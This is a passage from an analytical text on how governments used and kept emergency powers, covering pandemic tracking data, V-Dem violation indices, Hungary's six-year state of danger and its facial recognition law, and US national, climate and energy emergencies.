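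China dropped most health code checks in December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-COVID policy. The phone companies closed a separate national travel-tracking service that month and said they would delete its data. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed more than a billion pandemic records. Few other cities have given such a public account, and some found new uses for their codes. Shanghai turned its code into a general pass for public services, including transport and hospitals. This may be convenient for residents, but it keeps a single identifier in use across many parts of their lives. In May 2020 Hangzhou had proposed a permanent health score based on habits such as sleep, exercise and drinking, which was more intrusive and drew strong public criticism.

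### Norway's regulator steps in

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched Smittestopp ("infection stop"), a voluntary app, in April 2020. The app recorded users' GPS positions and Bluetooth contacts and sent both to a central server, which stored them for up to 30 days. The institute wanted to warn people who had been exposed to the virus and to study how the population moved under the restrictions, but users could not agree to one purpose and refuse the other.

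On 12 June, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, announced that it intended to ban the app from processing personal data. It argued that the institute had not shown that it needed location data, and that the benefits were too small to justify the intrusion. About 1.6 million people had downloaded the app, but only around 600,000 were still using it. Infections were low, and the institute was still testing the exposure warnings in three municipalities. Amnesty International, which had examined apps from several countries, ranked Smittestopp among the most alarming, along with those of Bahrain and Kuwait.

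The institute disagreed with the regulator but stopped collecting data three days later and deleted what it had. In December it launched a new app that used a system developed by Apple and Google. This app did not record location and kept the list of contacts on the phone. Norway's health officials had insisted that they needed the first design, but within six months the country had found a less intrusive one.

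### Why some data were deleted and some reused

Technical design offers the strongest protection, because nobody can reuse data that never reach a central server. Norway's second app left the government with little data to reuse. Singapore's design also kept the government from holding most people's contact lists, but it could not protect the lists that officials had uploaded. In Israel, the strict deletion rules applied only to the information that the Shin Bet extracted for the health ministry, and the much larger database it came from remained.

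A law can compensate for a weaker design only if it overrides older powers, as Singapore's ministers learned publicly. A promise to delete the data works better as a legal duty than as a statement of intent, but someone must still decide when the duty begins. Singapore left that decision to the government, which waited until 2024.

The Norwegian regulator could act before anyone had misused the data, because it asked whether the collection was necessary. Public exposure brought a remedy in Singapore and Zhengzhou only after the Singapore police had used the data and the Zhengzhou officials had changed the codes. The remedy in Zhengzhou is notable because the depositors could not rely on an independent court. But exposure depended on victims recognising what had happened to them, and people cannot see a quiet search of a database as they can see a red code on their phones.

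Norway's decision was also the easiest of the four, since few people were infected and the app was doing little good. A regulator would have found it much harder to stop a system that was clearly saving lives. Singapore also deleted its data in full only when the danger had largely passed. Until then it kept registration details in case the virus returned in a new form. A government facing floods or fires every year could give the same kind of reason indefinitely.

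### Violations of democratic standards

Tracking systems were only one of the ways governments used the pandemic. V-Dem, the research project whose democracy ratings also appear in the disaster studies, began monitoring emergency measures in spring 2020. Its first assessment, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020), rated 48 countries as at high risk of democratic decline and 47 as not at risk. This was partly a forecast, because it rated a country's risk higher if democracy there was already declining before the virus arrived.

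V-Dem then built an index of actual violations, PanDem, for 144 countries. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the most severe) and combines seven kinds of violation:

- discrimination against minorities
- breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, such as freedom from torture
- abusive enforcement, such as police beatings
- measures without a time limit
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
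- restrictions on the media

Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) report how many countries fell into each band over the first fifteen months.

| Quarter | No violations | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| July–September 2020 | 21 | 56 | 43 | 24 |
| October–December 2020 | 28 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| January–March 2021 | 32 | 51 | 42 | 19 |
| April–June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |

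The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 over the period. Most of the improvement came in 2020, and then it almost stopped. In mid-2021, 61 countries still had moderate or major violations, down from 96 a year earlier.

The most common violation was major limits on the media, which governments imposed in 98 of the 144 countries (68%) in at least one quarter. These limits were also among the hardest violations to justify on medical grounds, since harassing journalists does not slow a virus the way a curfew can. This suggests that opportunism was widespread, though some officials may sincerely have wanted to suppress dangerous rumours.

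Other counts depend on which restrictions researchers include. The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA found that 61% of countries had adopted restrictions that were illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary, the New Statesman (2021) reported. This figure covers both serious repression and restrictions that only lacked an end date. Elections recovered better than many people had feared. According to International IDEA records cited in a later review, *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule.

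A lower PanDem score does not mean that a country's democracy has recovered. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* explains that the index does not measure the level of democracy, so a score can improve simply because the police have stopped enforcing a curfew. The Economist Intelligence Unit's global democracy index, a broader measure that runs from 0 to 10, fell from 5.44 in 2019 to 5.28 in 2021. It barely changed in 2022, when most restrictions ended, and dropped to 5.17 in 2024.

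The pandemic may not have caused this. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, the countries with the biggest declines in 2021 were Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, and COVID-19 caused none of these declines. Tunisia is the least clear example, because its president seized emergency powers that July after protests partly about the government's handling of the virus.

Country studies also reach different conclusions. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites work arguing that the pandemic deepened an existing democratic decline in El Salvador, Hungary and India, and other work that found no such effect in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. It also cites evidence that countries with a stronger rule of law were at lower risk. These findings support the view that emergencies do the most harm where a government is already weakening the constraints on its power.

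### How often courts and legislatures pushed back

In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries and found that other institutions had often constrained the executive during the pandemic. In the figures they published in 2021, 82% of the countries had at least one such check. These findings run against the expectation of many theorists, including Posner and Vermeule, that courts and legislatures will step aside in a crisis.

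| Institution involved in oversight | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 52% | 68% | 30% |
| Courts | 41% | 55% | 27% |
| Regional or local governments | 34% | 40% | 28% |

These figures show that an institution took part, not that it effectively limited the executive. A parliament that the ruling party controls may approve whatever it receives. In at least ten countries, all authoritarian, the executive acted without any clear legal basis, according to a summary of the survey by Arnhart (2020), in *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic*.

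Court rulings also had very different effects. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, but the High Court declared this illegal the next month and parliament resumed work. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, judges ruled three times against arbitrary detentions under President Nayib Bukele. He defied them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved, as Kolvani and colleagues recount.

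Courts were not always assertive, even in secure democracies. *How Courts Behave in Times of Crisis* reports that Belgium's highest courts backed the government although constitutional lawyers had criticised the weak legal basis for its measures. *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic* goes further and calls the pandemic a textbook example of executives gaining power while parliaments and courts hold back. Even when a court insists on a proper law, as Israel's did in April 2020, the measure can continue for another year.

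Ginsburg and Versteeg offer a reason why checks on executive power survived better than theorists of emergency had predicted. Most of those theorists were thinking of wars and terrorism, in which the executive holds secret information and must act at once. A pandemic moves more slowly, information about it is spread across many places, and the national government needs local authorities to carry out its measures. The same is true of a drought. A hurricane or wildfire moves much faster, but the national government still depends on local officials who know the area, as the dispute over the National Guard after Katrina showed.

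In the United States, some governors ended up with less power than before. All 50 governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures then took away powers that governors had accumulated over generations. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, considers this a shortsighted overcorrection. As a result, governors in those states may have less authority to respond to the next flood or wildfire.

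## Hungary's six years of rule by decree

Hungary's government kept its emergency powers for years, while many American governors lost theirs after the pandemic. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" in March 2020, and it lasted until May 2026, apart from one break of four and a half months. The government cited the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but some of the more than a thousand emergency decrees it issued had nothing to do with either. The state of danger ended only after Orbán lost an election.

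Hungary also allowed police to use facial recognition against people at banned demonstrations. That power came from an ordinary law, and it outlasted the state of danger.

### From the pandemic to the war

The state of danger, one of several emergency regimes in Hungary's constitution, lets the government issue decrees that override acts of parliament. In 2020, Hungary responded to the pandemic with this regime, which the constitution then designed for natural disasters and industrial accidents.

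At first, each emergency decree expired after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend it. Within weeks, parliament gave up this check by approving in advance every decree the government might issue until the emergency ended. Critics compared the move to the 1933 law that let Hitler rule without parliament. The government replied that parliament could withdraw its approval at any time. According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary*, the minister Gergely Gulyás said the emergency would "end sooner than in most European countries".

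The first state of danger ended that June, but the government declared another in November, when infections rose again. It kept this one in force after lifting most pandemic restrictions.

| Period | Stated reason for the state of danger |
|---|---|
| 11 March to 18 June 2020 | COVID-19 |
| 19 June to 3 November 2020 | None in force |
| 4 November 2020 to 24 May 2022 | COVID-19 |
| 25 to 31 May 2022 | COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine |
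| 1 June 2022 to 13 May 2026 | The war in Ukraine |

The pandemic emergency was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Government by Decree*, a study by the Hungarian legal scholar Horváth (2026), counts 44 emergency decrees over the next three months. At least two-thirds dealt with the effects of the war, although their legal basis was the pandemic. Many were sensible, such as those on childcare for refugee children, but they show that the government used its powers under one emergency to deal with another.

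In May 2022, parliament amended the constitution to let the government declare a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day and carried over 37 pandemic decrees.

Since November 2022, a state of danger has lasted 30 days unless parliament authorises an extension, which can be up to 180 days. The constitution does not limit the number of extensions. The government regularly asked for the full 180 days, and parliament agreed each time. Horváth compared the three most recent authorising acts available to him and found them almost identical, down to the statement that the consequences of the war "have not changed in the recent period". In a debate in October 2024, an opposition member suggested returning to normal government because the war "could go on for a thousand days or more".

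The war was a real danger that sent refugees into Hungary and raised energy prices. But Ukraine was the only other European country to respond with a constitutional state of emergency. Poland and the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly, managed with ordinary laws, so the Hungarian government probably could have too.

### What the decrees did

Between March 2020 and the end of 2024, the government issued 3,160 decrees, of which 1,081 (34%) were emergency decrees. Daily News Hungary gives a much lower figure, over 170 in four years, partly because it counts only decrees tied to the war. But Horváth found that emergency decrees made up a similar share of all decrees in both emergencies, which implies several hundred for the war. The lower figure probably also leaves out decrees that had lapsed, since it is close to the 160 or so still in force in spring 2026.

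The government relied on emergency decrees less as each crisis eased. These decrees made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic, but less than a fifth in the last nine months of 2024. This partly supports Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency powers shrink with the danger. But although the government used its emergency power less, it could still override almost any law, and it did so in a new field whenever it chose.

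In all, 455 of the emergency decrees departed from an act of parliament, and they affected 224 different acts. The government overrode the electricity act most often, 37 times, followed by laws on public finance and economic stability. It overrode the main health care act only nine times.

Horváth found at least a hundred decrees with no clear connection to the emergency they cited. The count is a matter of judgement, because the law allowed emergency decrees to protect the stability of the economy, and almost any tax or subsidy affects it. Even so, some of the decrees are hard to defend. Citing the war, the government cut the tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27% to 5% and let a Catholic diocese fell trees on building sites for church schools. During the pandemic, it let local councils set their own rules for burning garden waste.

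Other decrees weakened people or institutions that stood in the government's way:

- In April 2020 the government created a special economic zone in Göd, a town near Budapest whose council opposed a large Samsung investment. It said that the zone would protect jobs during the pandemic.
- In February 2022 it restricted teachers' right to strike. The published explanation attacked "left-wing-affiliated" trade unions and did not say how the restriction would reduce the effects of the pandemic.
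- In April 2023 it allowed authorities to hold public hearings without the public in the room, citing the war. Residents of several towns were then fighting plans for battery factories.
- In February 2026 it ended court cases over the "solidarity contribution", a payment that municipalities must make to the state.

The February 2026 decree is the clearest example of the government using the emergency to concentrate power. Budapest was among the municipalities that had gone to court over the contribution. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026), the decree ended the pending cases and prevented the municipalities from seeking another remedy in court. The government therefore used an emergency over a foreign war to win its own dispute with municipalities about money.

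### Why parliament and the courts did not stop it

On paper, Hungary had several checks on emergency rule. Parliament could refuse an extension or repeal a decree, and the Constitutional Court could strike one down. The law also required each decree to be necessary and proportionate to the emergency.

None of these checks worked, because the same party controlled the institutions that had to apply them. Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. Parliament had elected every member of the Constitutional Court under this majority, and the court was reluctant to question emergency measures. A justice ministry official told parliament in 2024 that it was for the government to decide whether an emergency existed. The 180-day limit was formally a sunset clause, but it had little effect while the majority renewed the emergency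 every time. Each extension followed the correct procedure, so the emergency was lawful on paper, as Trujillo's had been.

The government had a two-thirds majority, so parliament would have passed almost any law it proposed without emergency decrees. But decrees were faster, and the government did not have to consult the public, assess their effects or publish its reasons. It published explanations for only 10 of the 1,081 decrees. An ordinary bill would have let teachers, towns and the opposition object before a measure took effect, and that public debate mattered more here than parliament's formal power.

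Parliament continued to sit and pass laws throughout, so Hungary was never governed entirely by decree. Orbán had also weakened the courts and other checks before 2020. The state of danger made it easier for him to use power he already had.

### How the election ended the state of danger

On 12 April 2026, Fidesz lost the general election decisively to the new Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar. The emergency was only one of the issues. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, names corruption as a primary reason for Fidesz's loss of support.

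Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May. About 160 emergency decrees, including ones on fuel prices and farm loans, would all lapse when it ended, and the new government needed a few weeks to replace them. The outgoing government refused, and the state of danger expired on 13 May.

Six years of emergency rule formally ended with an expiry date. Earlier expiry dates had repeatedly passed without effect while Fidesz expected to stay in office. After its defeat, an extension would have given the decree power to its opponents.

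### What the new parliament kept

At its first sitting on 9 May, the new parliament turned many of the decrees into ordinary law. The act, which fills about 45 pages of the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny (2026), took effect on 14 May, so the rules continued without a gap. According to its preamble, the act is meant to keep certain rules, either for a transitional period or as part of the normal legal order.

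Most of what parliament kept is economic:

- **Mortgages:** The reference rate for many home loans may not exceed its level of 27 October 2021.
- **Farm loans:** Farmers hit by the frost and drought of 2025, and pig farmers, can postpone repayments until 30 November 2026. Farms that had to kill their animals because of foot-and-mouth disease have until 30 June 2027.
- **Fuel:** Petrol costs Hungarian drivers at most 595 forints a litre and diesel 615. Companies need a minister's approval to export either, and a minister can put another company in charge of a filling station that has shut down.
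- **Food imports:** Sellers must notify the food safety authority before bringing certain farm products into the country, or risk a fine of up to 40% of the goods' value.
- **Policing:** Police officers remain in juvenile reformatories, where residents must be able to report abuse to them without the staff's knowledge.

Parliament also kept limits on shops' profit margins but raised them. Daily News Hungary adds that police may temporarily close premises linked to organised crime. The law firm DLA Piper's *Regulatory Updates from Hungary* (2026) lists simpler administrative procedures among the rules kept. It interprets the act as an attempt to save useful rules while restoring the normal order, in which acts of parliament rank above decrees.

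These rules are residual powers, and their survival fits Higgs's account. Borrowers, drivers and farmers had come to depend on them, so even a government that opposed rule by decree could not simply let them lapse. But while France kept powers over terrorism suspects after its state of emergency, Hungary mainly kept price controls and financial relief, and some of its rules have end dates.

Parliament kept the contents of many decrees, but the government lost the power to issue new ones without declaring another state of danger. It could still declare one, because an ordinary act cannot change the constitution's emergency clause. Tisza also has a two-thirds majority of its own, so the parliamentary check on a new emergency would again depend on the governing party.

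### Facial recognition at banned demonstrations

In February 2025, Orbán warned the organisers of Budapest Pride, the annual march for LGBTQ rights, not to bother preparing for that year's event. The following month, the Hungarian National Assembly passed *Act III of 2025* within a day and without public consultation. The act bans demonstrations that breach a 2021 child protection law, which restricted minors' access to content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or gender change. Anyone who attends a banned march despite a police warning commits a petty offence and can be fined up to €500.

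The act is an ordinary law that did not rest on the state of danger, and its stated reason is the protection of children. A constitutional amendment supported it by placing children's rights above every other right except the right to life (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025).

Hungarian police could use facial recognition in criminal investigations from 2015. In 2024 parliament extended its use to petty offences punishable by detention. The 2025 act extended it to all petty offences, including jaywalking, which allowed police to use it against peaceful demonstrators.

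Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) describe how the system works in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur*, which they sent to a United Nations expert:

1. Police film the demonstration, as they do at almost all of them, or obtain footage from other cameras.
2. An officer opens a petty offence case, which can happen on the spot and does not need a judge's approval.
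3. Police send a still image of a face to the system, which converts it into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face.
4. The system compares the template with a national register and returns codes for the five closest matches.
5. Police decide whether one of the five is the suspect.

The register includes photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences, so it covers far more people than a list of known offenders would. Demonstrators cannot lawfully avoid identification by covering their faces, which is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

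The system may also break European Union law. The EU's AI Act bans police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, with narrow exceptions, such as for serious crimes. In *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, Simon, Iwańska and colleagues (2025) argue from the wording of the Hungarian law that the system counts as real-time because police can connect to it directly and identify people within moments. The authorities later refused to disclose the software's name, accuracy or speed. A European Commission spokesperson agreed that real-time recognition of Pride participants would breach the act, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, but that leaves open whether the Hungarian system works in real time.

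There is no evidence that police used the system against people at Budapest Pride. The city held the march in June 2025 as a municipal event, and several hundred thousand people came. The authorities announced that they would not open petty offence cases against participants, and without such a case police cannot lawfully request facial recognition. Police did act against organisers, investigating Budapest's mayor and recommending charges against the organiser of a banned march in the city of Pécs.

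The rights groups argue that the possibility of being identified is enough to keep people away from demonstrations. The turnout in Budapest suggests it did not deter a large crowd in a city with a sympathetic mayor. It may still have deterred people from smaller events, where each face is easier to pick out, but nobody has measured this.

The legal basis for the ban weakened in 2026. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ, 2026), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the child protection law had left the ban without content by July. Budapest Pride took place again in June. On 13 October, parliament approved changes to the child protection law. *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Agence France-Presse called the changes the first significant step towards lifting the restrictions.

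Facial recognition for petty offences outlasted the government that introduced it. In June 2026, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) was still asking the new parliament to restore the earlier limits, and it is unclear whether parliament has done so. An intrusive tool can last longer under an ordinary law than under emergency powers. The facial recognition law stays in force until parliament removes it, whereas the emergency decrees lapsed with the state of danger unless parliament acted to keep them.

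### The drought of 2026

Less than three months after the state of danger ended, the new government faced an ecological emergency. In the summer of 2026, extreme heat and drought lowered the Danube to record levels. The Paks nuclear power station, which takes its cooling water from the river and normally generates nearly half of Hungary's electricity, shut down three of its four reactors.

The government responded with emergency energy-saving measures, as described in Xinhua's *Hungary lifts emergency energy-saving measures as heat relents* (2026).

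| Measure | Voluntary or mandatory | After 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower electricity use by households, companies and municipalities | Voluntary | Request for reduced use ended |
| Remote work in the public sector | Mandatory | Ended |
| No decorative lighting on public buildings | Apparently mandatory | Lights allowed again |
| No freight trains from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Mandatory | Trains allowed again |

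Magyar announced the easing on 7 August, after slightly cooler weather had reduced demand for power. He still asked people to save energy and water, and the government prepared plans in case the river fell again. Forecasters expected temperatures to climb back to between 35 and 38 degrees the following week, and they forecast no significant rain.

The legal basis of these measures is unclear. A request to use less electricity needs no special power, and a government can normally tell its own staff to work from home and switch off the lights on its own buildings. The ban on freight trains must have had some legal basis, perhaps an energy or transport law, but Xinhua does not name one or mention a new state of danger. The constitution would arguably have allowed a state of danger, since its emergency clause covers natural disasters that endanger life and property.

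Orbán's government kept emergency powers for years over a war abroad, while Magyar's government eased its measures during a drought that was still threatening Hungary's power supply. This fits the Israel Democracy Institute's finding that the effect of an emergency depends largely on who is in office.

But one episode proves very little. The government was new and popular, and it had just replaced one that voters associated with emergency rule. It needed electricity savings, which people had good reason to make, and there was no organised opposition to suppress. It also had a large enough majority to pass an urgent law if it needed one, although so did Orbán.

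One summer of restraint does not show that the new government will always limit itself. Carothers considers its intentions seriously democratic but describes its power as unusually sweeping. By August it had removed the president, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the state media, according to Euronews' *Built to last, gone in months* (2026). Tisza may need this power to dismantle a system that Fidesz built to outlast its time in office, but a drought lasting several years would be a much harder test of its restraint.

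## Climate and energy emergencies in the United States

Hungary's government could keep renewing its emergency because the ruling party controlled parliament, but an American president can keep an emergency in force even when a majority of Congress votes to end it.

Environmental campaigners wanted President Joe Biden to use this power against climate change, but he never declared a climate emergency. President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration has used it mainly to promote fossil fuels. Federal courts have since rejected several of his emergency measures. But their rulings often come late, and they leave the declared emergency in force.

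### How Congress lost its veto

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. Three years earlier, a Senate committee had found four still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on the History channel's website. The Act ended all four. It also requires presidents to announce any new emergency publicly and to renew it every year to keep it in force.

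The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that a president's emergency powers come from many laws other than the Act, and that the president must name the law the government will use. Some powers are minor, such as waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea. Others let the president take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

Besides the 137 powers that a declaration unlocks, some emergency provisions need no declaration. The law professor Elena Chachko puts the total number of emergency provisions at about 150 in *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (Notice & Comment). According to Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026), nearly 100 provisions require only a declaration. A president who declares an emergency over one danger can therefore use some powers that have little to do with it.

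Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, by passing a concurrent resolution with a simple majority in each house. The Supreme Court ruled out this kind of "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case in which the House of Representatives had overturned the government's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

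The same reasoning applied to the National Emergencies Act, so Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Chachko points out that Congress gave up its legislative vetoes without taking back the powers they were supposed to control. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every senator votes, 34 can keep an emergency in force against the other 66 and the entire House.

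Congress failed to end Trump's border wall emergency in his first term and, more recently, one of the emergencies behind his tariffs. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but Biden signed that resolution.

Chachko counts 54 national emergencies still active, up from 30 in 2013, while The Preamble counts 48. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. The oldest, from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, is still in force. Counts may differ partly because the status of some emergencies is unclear. For example, no president seems to have ended or renewed a second Iran emergency, declared in 1980. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, then continued as before. The yearly renewal was supposed to make presidents reconsider each emergency, but it has become close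 to a formality.

### The campaign for a climate emergency

From 2021, environmental groups and some Democrats in Congress urged Biden to declare climate change a national emergency. They wanted him to stop crude oil exports, suspend offshore drilling leases, restrict foreign trade and investment in fossil fuels, and pay factories to make clean-energy equipment. Pressure peaked in July 2022, when Senate talks on a climate bill appeared to have collapsed.

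The case for an emergency declaration rested on speed. *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (Lazar and Wallace, 2025) quotes the law professor Mark Nevitt, who argued that climate change requires immediate action, that ordinary laws would not be enough, and that emergency laws already give the president substantial authority to act. No legislature has come close to the pace of emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. *Climate emergency and securitization politics* (Albert, 2022) cites an estimate that the world would have to cut emissions by 5% to 7% every year until 2050, and rich countries by 10% to 15%.

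Goitein objects because she sees emergency powers as a stopgap, not a way around Congress when it has refused to act, however good the cause. She applies this rule to both parties. When Biden used emergency powers in 2022 to cancel student debt after Congress had failed to pass a solution, she considered it similar to Trump's border wall emergency.

Events partly supported her. In August 2022, a few weeks after the talks seemed to have failed, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate spending law. There had been time to legislate, although the law passed only because one senator, Joe Manchin, changed his position. Campaigners could fairly reply that such an important policy should not depend on one vote.

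Lazar and Wallace count 2,364 declarations of climate emergency by late 2024, from town councils to national governments. Almost all are symbolic, drawing attention to the problem without giving the executive any new legal power. Albert cites research which found that most led at best to gradual changes in policy. The number of declarations is therefore not evidence that governments are using climate change to gain power.

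### Mittiga on legitimacy and safety

Nevitt wanted the president to use powers that Congress had already granted. The political theorist Ross Mittiga asks whether a government could be justified in going further and restricting democracy itself. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, bases his answer on legitimacy, or a government's right to rule. His argument has five steps:

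1. A government must keep its citizens safe, now and in the future, to be legitimate at all. Mittiga calls this foundational legitimacy.
2. It must normally also use its power in ways that citizens can accept. He calls this contingent legitimacy, because the standards change. People once expected rulers to have the right ancestry or religion, and many now expect democracy and individual rights.
3. When the two conflict, safety comes first, because nobody can enjoy democracy or rights in a society that has collapsed.
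4. Climate change threatens safety on that scale, and democratic decisions or individual rights sometimes block action against it. Voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax, for example, and protests in France defeated a fuel tax.
5. If there is no other way to prevent catastrophe, legitimacy may therefore require some authoritarian measures.

Mittiga gives examples of such measures. A government might restrict meat consumption, censor climate disinformation, or take over energy companies. It might bar people with close ties to polluting industries or a history of denying climate change from public office. It could also create a body able to overturn referendums against climate policies.

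Mittiga says such measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the danger requires. He argues that the Chilean government failed this test in 2019, when it responded to protests over metro fares by declaring martial law and imposing curfews. It could have calmed the protests peacefully, and it was itself the main source of the danger. Mittiga also denies that a fully authoritarian state such as China is legitimate merely because it acts on climate change. He presents his conclusion as a warning to act early, before only authoritarian measures are left.

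These conditions would exclude many pretexts if someone independent applied them, but Mittiga does not settle who that should be. He discusses the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides that an emergency exists, and observes that nearly all governments have emergency provisions. If the executive judges for itself whether its measures are necessary, it can easily satisfy Mittiga's conditions formally, as Orbán's government satisfied Hungarian law.

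### Crisis or emergency?

Lazar and Wallace reply that climate change is a crisis but not an emergency. Anyone can call a serious danger a crisis, but a legal emergency begins only when the proper authority declares one, and the danger must be urgent, sudden and temporary, so that ordinary laws cannot deal with it. They accept that climate change is urgent and dangerous, but argue that there is time to make laws. In their view, people who want emergency rule believe that democracies will not act, rather than that they cannot, and want to override that choice.

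They also doubt that emergency rule would work. One country cannot stop global warming alone, so its government could not show that suspending democracy was necessary unless other large polluters did the same. Frequent talk of emergencies may also make people less willing to obey orders during real ones. Some residents already resist wildfire evacuation orders because they consider such orders an abuse of power.

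Their historical example is Germany's Weimar Republic, whose leaders repeatedly used emergency powers when parliament could not agree. This made rule by decree seem normal by the time Hitler took office in 1933. A president who used emergency powers for the climate would similarly make it easier for the next president to use them for something else.

In his reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) agrees that emergency powers need strict limits but rejects the requirement that an emergency be sudden and temporary. Suppose scientists discover an asteroid likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century. Countries could prevent a catastrophe only by starting at once and working together for decades. Mittiga considers this an emergency, although it would be neither sudden nor brief.

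The analogy works against their definition, since most people would call the asteroid an emergency. But it does not show that a president should be able to bypass the legislature, which would have decades to fund a way to stop the asteroid. The underlying dispute is about what should happen if the legislature refuses. Mittiga thinks that a government that fails to protect people from such a danger loses its claim to rule. Lazar and Wallace think that overriding an elected legislature because it made the wrong choice itself ends democratic rule.

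Mittiga also complains that his critics misread him, saying he plainly does not want to keep people with unorthodox climate views out of office or to have experts rule. But his earlier article said governments "might also justifiably" bar people with a history of climate denial from office if nothing else would work. That is weaker than advocating a ban, but it gave his critics a reason for concern.

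His own proposal is to give legal authority to citizens' assemblies, ideally with members chosen by lot, and to use mass protest to force governments to act. He accepts that some people would find the resulting policies authoritarian, even though more citizens would have helped make them. Albert similarly hopes that an emergency mobilisation could widen democratic participation, but warns that it could also end in unchecked state power and repression. Unlike an emergency declaration, a citizens' assembly would at least move power away from the president.

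### Do democracies handle climate change worse?

Mittiga's argument matters in practice only if authoritarian measures would work better than democratic ones. Lazar and Wallace argue that democracies do better, and that research cited in Mittiga's own 2021 article supports this, especially for democracies with low corruption.

First, leaders need accurate information, and people in a democracy can safely report failures. Local officials in China have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose or placed them in clean areas. Others have falsified emissions data or cut off electricity to meet their targets.

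Second, affected communities can force a democratic government to correct its mistakes. After officials in the Canadian province of British Columbia ignored local expertise during wildfires, the Tsilhqot'in Nation, an indigenous people who had managed fires there for millennia, demanded changes. The province then adopted an emergency management system in which indigenous, local and provincial authorities plan together. The system is still new and untested.

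Mittiga replies that the few available studies do not show a clear advantage for either kind of government, and that nearly all governments have failed. Annual global emissions have grown by more than 50% since countries signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Two democracies, the United States and India, and one dictatorship, China, together produce 42.6% of the total. He thinks corruption and economic development matter more than the type of government.

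Other researchers take positions between the two. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) accepts that democracies may do better on average, but finds wide variation among them and argues that fossil fuel interests can capture either kind of government. According to *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, autocracies also differ widely, depending on the combination of their fossil fuel wealth and the limits on their rulers. Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change*, says there is notably little research on climate politics in authoritarian countries.

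The evidence for a democratic advantage is therefore modest, but there is even less evidence that concentrated power cuts emissions faster. Mittiga's own argument requires authoritarian measures to be necessary and likely to succeed, and on present evidence they do not meet those conditions.

### The National Energy Emergency

Trump declared an energy emergency under the same law that the climate campaigners had wanted Biden to use. He declared that the country's energy production and generating capacity were insufficient, and that this was "an unusual and extraordinary threat". According to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), his order cited rising demand from artificial intelligence and data centres. In January 2026 he extended the emergency for another year, and Diamond writes that Trump gave no further explanation.

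The Brennan Center records that Trump also expanded the emergency to cover mineral production in March 2025 and coal power for national defence in February 2026. On 20 April 2026 he issued five more decisions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct investment in domestic industry. The emergency allows him to waive the usual limits on that power.

Federal agencies have relied on the declaration to shorten environmental reviews of energy and mining projects. In April 2025, the Interior Department announced procedures to complete reviews in 14 or 28 days, instead of the year or two they could take before. Agencies have also used the emergency to challenge state environmental laws. They have thus used an energy emergency to weaken environmental protection, the opposite of what the climate campaigners had intended.

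The best-known measures are orders that keep old power plants running. The energy secretary issues them under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets him act whenever he "determines that an emergency exists", as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains. This does not require a national emergency, so the secretary could have issued the same orders without Trump's declaration. Earlier administrations used section 202(c) for a few days at a time in extreme weather.

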